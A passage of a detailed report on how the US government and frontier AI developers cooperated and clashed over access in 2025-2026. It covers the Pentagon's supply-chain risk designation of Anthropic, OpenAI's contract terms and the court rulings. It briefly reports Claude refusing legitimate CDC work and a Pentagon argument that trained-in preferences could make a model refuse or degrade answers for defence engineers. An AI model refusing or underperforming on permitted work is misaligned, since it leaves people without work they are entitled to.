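# Government and company relations over access to frontier AI: why cooperation and restriction alternate so quickly

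## What do AI developers and governments want from each other, and what tools can each use?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build most of them, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and xAI. Governments buy these models and examine them for dangers. Since June 2026, the US government has also helped decide who else gets them. Officials and journalists call all three "access", although a government can have one without the others.

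### Three kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is an agency running a model for its own work. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The agency gets abilities it could not easily build itself, and the company gets a large customer. The company fears that the customer will use the model for something the model does badly or something the company thinks is wrong. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon fears that a supplier will have a say in military decisions.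 In a September 2026 ruling, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted as reasonable the worry that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Governments also want to test models to learn what anyone could do with them. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it only refuses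 their requests.

The government gets early warning from this, and the developer gets feedback. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several risks to the two sides. Companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and federal systems that hold such details become a target for attackers. If major developers don't take part, the government learns nothing about their models. Companies also worry about delay. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that industry representatives had argued that a longer review window would slow product releases.

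Control over other users is the newest and most contentious kind. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI released them first to a small group of "trusted partners", organisations that get a new model before, or instead of, the general public, and told the government who they were. The government wants to give the defenders of banks, hospitals and utilities a head start over attackers who would use the same model to find flaws in software. The company gives up sales for a time and accepts an official's judgement about its customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability within weeks.

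A government can be in conflict with a company over one kind of access while cooperating with it on another. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with strong cyber capabilities. At the time, the Pentagon was still defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court.

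### The US bodies involved

- The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces, and its head can exclude a supplier from defence systems.
- The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences.
- CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and sits within Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
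- The White House directs the other agencies by executive order, and its staff also deal with the companies themselves.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy and advises on which models need early review.

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's current listing. Its budget of $10 million a year is tiny for its task and about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

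These bodies don't always agree. On 3 September 2026, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### What a government can do

Procurement contracts are the ordinary tool, and any agency with a budget can use them, but they are slow to set up. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Agencies can also use contracts to set terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" of a model into every contract for AI services. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another vendor if a company won't accept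 its terms.

A voluntary testing agreement needs only the signatures of CAISI and the developer to take effect, and no statute requires a developer to sign one. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

The White House used a looser kind of promise on 29 September 2026, when six technology companies signed a one-page accord on audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In it, the signatories set out what they "believe each company should implement". A former official who had negotiated binding security agreements with companies said in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would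 strike out "believe" and "should". The parties have since set some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A supply-chain risk designation is far harsher. It is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work on its contracts. The government can make this finding under section 4713 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) or section 3252 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. The statutes are similar but differ in who may use them, whose conduct counts as a risk, and what the supplier is told beforehand.

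| | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | The head of any executive agency | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| Source of the risk | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system |
| What it protects | Information technology in general, including cloud services | National security systems and the technology bought for them |
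| Internal step | Joint recommendation by the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials |
| Written finding | The action is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Yes, with 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent | The statute requires none |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |

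Under the urgent route in section 4713, the agency head acts first, then sends the notice and considers the supplier's reply as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this route against Anthropic on 3 March 2026, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that no American company had received such a designation before.

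Legally, a designation requires a federal contractor to stop using the excluded product in performing the contract, but the contractor may keep it for unrelated business. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, warned early on that the Pentagon might informally enforce a wider ban than section 3252 allows. Customers may also cancel out of caution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so the designation threatened much more than the $200 million agreement.

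Export controls can work faster still. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is-informed letter" requiring a licence for a named item, which takes effect at once. Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, covering its Mythos and Fable models. The regulation it invoked allows a letter only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown called the use of this power over AI models novel. Commerce had long held that using software remotely, without any transfer of code or technology, is not an export.

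The president alone can issue executive orders, without a hearing or vote. They direct agencies, and a company has to obey only where a statute gives an agency power over it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a mild example. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could offer the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. A president can also rescind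 an order as quickly as issue one. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Informal requests need no procedure. Any official with enough standing can make one, and it works as soon as the company agrees. The GPT-5.6 request was informal. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That statement can be true even though the request was made, because a company that agrees to a request has not received an order. The company therefore also has little to challenge in court.

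### What a company can do

A usage policy is a company's rules on what customers may not do with its model, and it binds customers once they agree to it. The policy that Anthropic applied to Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits caused trouble even though Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. OpenAI also says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

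A company can train safeguards into a model so that it refuses some requests. It can do this without anyone's permission, but changing the safeguards usually means training and delivering a new version. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, met such refusals while using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic then worked to fix them. On its commercial service Anthropic also runs separate safeguards that can spot harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In place of these, Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

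Staged release means giving a model to a few customers before the rest. A company can do this overnight and without anyone's permission. Anthropic offered Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. The June executive order invites developers to choose such partners together with the government.

Refusing to sell is a company's bluntest tool and, in ordinary commerce, its safest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, makes refusal riskier. Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might invoke it to obtain Claude without restrictions. He did not, and Mortlock and colleagues describe the power to compel such a sale as theoretical.

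Companies can sue, and sometimes their customers can too. A legal technology firm with employees in Canada sued over the June export letter. But an agency can exclude a company in a day, and the company may then wait half a year or more to learn whether the exclusion was lawful. Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March 2026, six days after its designation, one under each statute. The district court in California ruled for it on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit then refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Fuller rulings came on 27 August in California and 25 September in Washington. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To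 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### The main turns, August 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Turn | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
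| 27 February 2026 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 3 March 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | National Law Review |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
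| 12 June 2026 | Commerce requires a licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Mayer Brown |
| 26 June 2026 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | Mayer Brown |
| 27 August 2026 | The district court in California sets aside the section 3252 designation | National Law Review |
| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | National Law Review |
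| 29 September 2026 | Six companies, Anthropic among them, sign the White House accord | Homeland Security Newswire |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House and the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord | CNA |

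## How did the Pentagon go from contracting with Anthropic to excluding it?

Until late 2025 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier, even though Anthropic's usage policy already contained the two limits that later led to the break between them. Accounts of when the work began differ because they refer to different products. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a law firm's note to contractors, puts Claude on the Pentagon's classified network in 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also dates defence and intelligence use of Claude to that year. Other accounts give March 2025, when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

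In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, gave Claude the highest cloud security approval for unclassified work. The $200 million agreement came in July. In August the GSA agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. The Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk at any of these points, and the record contains no sign of one before 2 March 2026.

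Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025 and took over its AI work in August. He then began scrutinising Anthropic's contracts, some from the Biden administration, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026).

In September 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

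Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described both bans as narrow. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance. It also supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Amodei defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved, and he allowed that even these might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

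### What the negotiators disagreed about

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, read them as a fight over whether an AI developer can bar the military from particular uses, rather than over access to Claude itself.

On surveillance, the two sides disagreed about whether existing law is a good enough limit. Amodei argued that legislators had not written the law with AI in mind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, for millions of people. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An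 "all lawful uses" term would permit the government to buy and analyze these records, so Anthropic would have conceded the point in dispute by accepting it.

Amodei's argument about weapons was mostly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. In an email of 15 January, he set out Anthropic's proposed safeguards and wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In one email, Michael mentioned the threat environment and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful use.

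The argument was hard to settle because neither man was asking for anything illegal and the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". The Pentagon meant surveillance that the law forbids, while Anthropic also included some that the law allows. A ban on Anthropic's terms could therefore restrict the Pentagon even if it had no wish to conduct what it called mass surveillance, and existing law did not prohibit everything Anthropic wanted to rule out.

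Michael worried about what would happen in an emergency. According to Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), he asked Amodei in early December to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and Claude able to help stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged him. The two sides gave starkly different accounts of this conversation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. Still, if Michael's account is right, his concern is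 easy to understand, because an exception that depends on a phone call gives the supplier a role in the operation, even if the supplier offered it as a concession.

Michael told Pirate Wires that a second incident was the real "trigger point." After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid carried out with Palantir, a data analytics firm that uses Claude, a senior Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask how Claude had been used. Michael saw this as an attempt to obtain classified information, and he alleged that Anthropic had implied it could cut off support for an operation it disliked. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and had raised no concerns with industry partners outside routine technical talks.

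The court papers describe what appears to be the same episode, but they don't name the executive or explain what the executive questioned. They show that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it excluded Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The executive's question therefore probably damaged trust without threatening an operation.

### The ultimatum and the announcements of 27 February

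By January both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for the Pentagon's AI contracts and said it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February a Pentagon official threatened to cut Anthropic off, but conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

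Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that none of his many other vendors had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act instead.

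On the night of 25 February, the Pentagon sent Anthropic what its officials called a final offer. Amodei said the wording made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). In his public statement on 26 February, he pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused the demand and repeated his offer to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another supplier.

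Talks continued into Friday. For Anthropic, the last obstacle was the analysis of bulk data collected from Americans, such as search histories, location records and card transactions. The company learned that afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude for this, and would not agree to it.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and similar users would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, but that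 Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

That ban on commercial activity went much further than refusing to buy Claude. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Venable compared it with the ban on equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The Huawei ban also applied to contractors' non-federal work, but Congress had expressly authorised it. Venable's lawyers knew of no comparable precedent in procurement law for Hegseth's ban.

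Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. In the memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He attributed the increased risk to the company's terms of service, its supposed wish for an approval role, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its questions about the use of Claude in an operation.

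Yet Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur while trying to sign a contract with it. More plausibly, the designation was at least partly a means of pressure or punishment that officials pursued alongside the talks. In his 5 March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also described the preceding days' conversations as productive and announced that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

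### OpenAI's agreement of the same night

Within hours of the announcements, the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI to use its models on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the contract and an amendment on surveillance that the parties added on 2 March. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

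OpenAI listed three "red lines", two of which closely matched Anthropic's. But the contract puts them into effect differently.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Wide use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", subject to law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that current law allows | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data (added 2 March) |
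| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until the models are reliable and proper safeguards exist | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit in dispute | No taking over decisions that require human approval under the same authorities |
| Enforcement | The contract; no ability to see or stop the Pentagon's use | Cloud-only service, safeguards that OpenAI runs, and cleared OpenAI staff |

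The difference is clearest in the weapons clause. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold whatever the Pentagon's own policy was. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it adds little to that rule. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that a later change would not loosen it. The published extract only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it refers to "Department policy" without giving a date.

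OpenAI relies more heavily on where the model runs. It provides the service only from the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle to some uses, such as a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal. But it may not rule out a weapon with a dependable data link, and the protection would disappear if a later contract allowed models on devices.

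On surveillance, the amendment brought OpenAI much closer to what Anthropic had asked for. The original clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording also covers commercially bought data, which was the problem Amodei had raised, and it keeps the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The remaining gap comes from the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Amodei had warned that a model could collect more information about Americans than its user meant it to, and a ban on deliberate surveillance does not obviously cover that.

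In a message to staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He apologised for the tone the next day and said the message did not reflect his considered views. But the two companies' terms did differ in practice. In late March, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) said that OpenAI's exact language would probably not satisfy Anthropic, and called this a substantial and perhaps insurmountable obstacle to a new deal.

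OpenAI also kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. OpenAI can run and update the filters that check how the Pentagon uses its service, whereas Anthropic handed over a finished model that it could not alter, monitor or shut down. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier interfering mid-operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. But OpenAI accepted a contract that opens with "all lawful purposes" and mostly takes its limits from the government's own rules. That concession, and perhaps a less bitter relationship, seems to explain better than fear of interference why OpenAI got a contract and Anthropic got a designation.

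The Pentagon was already seeking more AI suppliers. Axios reported that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and an official claimed that one of them had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work too. Around 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other AI suppliers, which made it less dependent on Claude, the first model on its classified networks.

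### Who should set limits on military use?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law that binds him, but nobody elects Anthropic's executives. If Congress and the courts allow an operation, it is odd for a software company's terms of service to forbid it, especially since the company cannot see the classified facts that might justify it. Trump and Hegseth both made this point on 27 February, though they mixed it with insults.

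Michael also made a practical argument. WTOP News reported his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target. He wanted AI for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence programme, and he asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Anthropic's wording does not settle that question. Its usage policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", and a laser that destroys an unmanned drone may not be lethal. But the laser would seem to fit Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without a human. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide such cases.

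Anthropic accepted most of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only that a supplier may decline to provide a product for a task it believes the product cannot perform safely. Developers know things about their models' failures that a buyer may not. The argument is strongest for weapons, where the dispute was about reliability and further testing could in principle resolve it.

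Anthropic's case is harder to make on surveillance. It complained that the law is out of date, and democracies usually fix outdated laws by passing new ones. Amodei himself noted that members of both parties in Congress had already opposed the government's purchases of personal data. But a company does not have to help with something it considers wrong just because Congress has not yet banned it. Anthropic was refusing its own services, and it could not stop the government from conducting surveillance with another model.

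If the two sides could not agree, the obvious solution was to part ways. Procurement rules let an agency end a contract for its own convenience or refuse to award the next one. In serious cases, it can seek to bar a company from federal work after giving notice and a chance to respond. The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, considered "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language and noted that Anthropic was willing to either continue under the existing contract or let it end. The Pentagon's argument from democratic accountability is a good reason to buy from another company, but not to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their private business.

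Michael gave a reason for going beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. According to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, he argued in March that the policy preferences in Claude's training could "pollute the supply chain" and leave soldiers with ineffective weapons or body armour. This might happen if, for example, an engineer at an arms company asked Claude for help with a design and Claude refused or gave a worse answer because of its training. Fortune (2026) reported on deadline day that Anthropic enforced its two limits partly through safeguards built into its models, but the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy on Pentagon work.

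But the evidence for the danger is thin. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. OpenAI, which the Pentagon chose instead, also trains its models for safety and refused to supply the Pentagon with versions without that training, so any danger from a supplier's built-in preferences would apply to OpenAI too.

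### How the exclusion worked in practice

Civilian agencies reacted to the president's post almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, ordered Anthropic to stop work and told its teams to pause projects that used the company's models. In a message, the State Department gave the reason as "Per POTUS" (the president), and none of these agencies had itself found that Anthropic was a risk.

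The Pentagon moved more slowly because it had more to remove. The removal order of 5 March set a 180-day period, which ended at the start of September. It covered systems, networks and approved purchasing lists, and extended the ban to all current and future defence contracts.

Officials differed on what the ban meant for contractors. Hegseth's post prohibited any commercial activity with Anthropic. His letter of 3 March under section 3252 covered only products and services for national security systems. Outlook Business reported that contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude on Pentagon projects. In March, Justice Department lawyers gave the California court a much narrower reading of the section 3252 designation. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, that reading allowed a contractor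 to keep Claude for other federal or commercial work, and even to use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon would need some other authority to forbid that last use.

A cautious contractor would probably obey the widest version of the restriction. Trade associations told the court that contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and complained that nobody had explained what to do with products already made with Claude's help. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers for non-Pentagon work, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

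Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. On 26 March the California court suspended the measures it was reviewing, so nobody can say how accurate that forecast was. The company's wider business survived, and it went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

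For the Pentagon, the main burden was replacing Claude. Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform that helps officers identify targets. In March, Michael explained why removal would take time, according to The Hans India: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop." The Pentagon planned to use the six months to move to OpenAI's systems.

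Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Amodei had offered to provide the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition needed. In the Pentagon's defence, pulling a working system out of a war could endanger soldiers, so a gradual withdrawal might be safer even if the supplier really was a risk. But six months of wartime use fits badly with Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable the model during operations.

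In April, while the phase-out was under way, the Pentagon's NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic product, according to news reports in the court record. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because of its ability to find and repair software flaws.

By 10 September, just after the 180 days ran out, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). That is fast for a military computer system, but a tenth of the work remained after the deadline. In October the BBC reported that Claude was still in the Maven system, while the Pentagon said that the use of Claude had ended.

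Michael gave a more careful answer on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out other uses, such as cyber defence. He still called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk, and said its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic had defended in February. He may have been thinking of the company's commercial policy, which is stricter than the one it wrote for the Pentagon and would apply to a weapons maker buying Claude on the open market.

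## What have the courts said about the exclusion?

Anthropic won one case and lost the other, and both rulings stand. A federal trial judge in California threw out the designation under section 3252, along with the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713, so the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

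### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under both statutes on the same day, but Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. A supplier that receives a section 4713 notice has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic challenged the other actions in the trial court in California: the section 3252 designation, the president's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

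Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, heard the California case. The Washington panel consisted of Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, and Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee. In April, Lin declined to pause her case while the Washington case went ahead, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), so two courts considered the same dispute at the same time.

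### The first rulings, in March and April

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended all the measures before her until a final ruling. An Associated Press report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* (2026), quoted her view that these "broad punitive measures" could "cripple Anthropic". But the order only restored the situation on 27 February before the president's post. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

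On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them for later, and weighed only the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but pointed to Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They thought it would be worse to make the military keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

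Lin had also left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, so the two orders conflict less than they seem to. Together they created the current arrangement, in which civilian agencies may use Anthropic's models and the Pentagon may exclude them.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the decision. The court joined the two petitions.

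### How two definitions led to opposite results

Both statutes define a "supply chain risk" in a single long sentence, and much of the wording is the same. These are the parts that matter here:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
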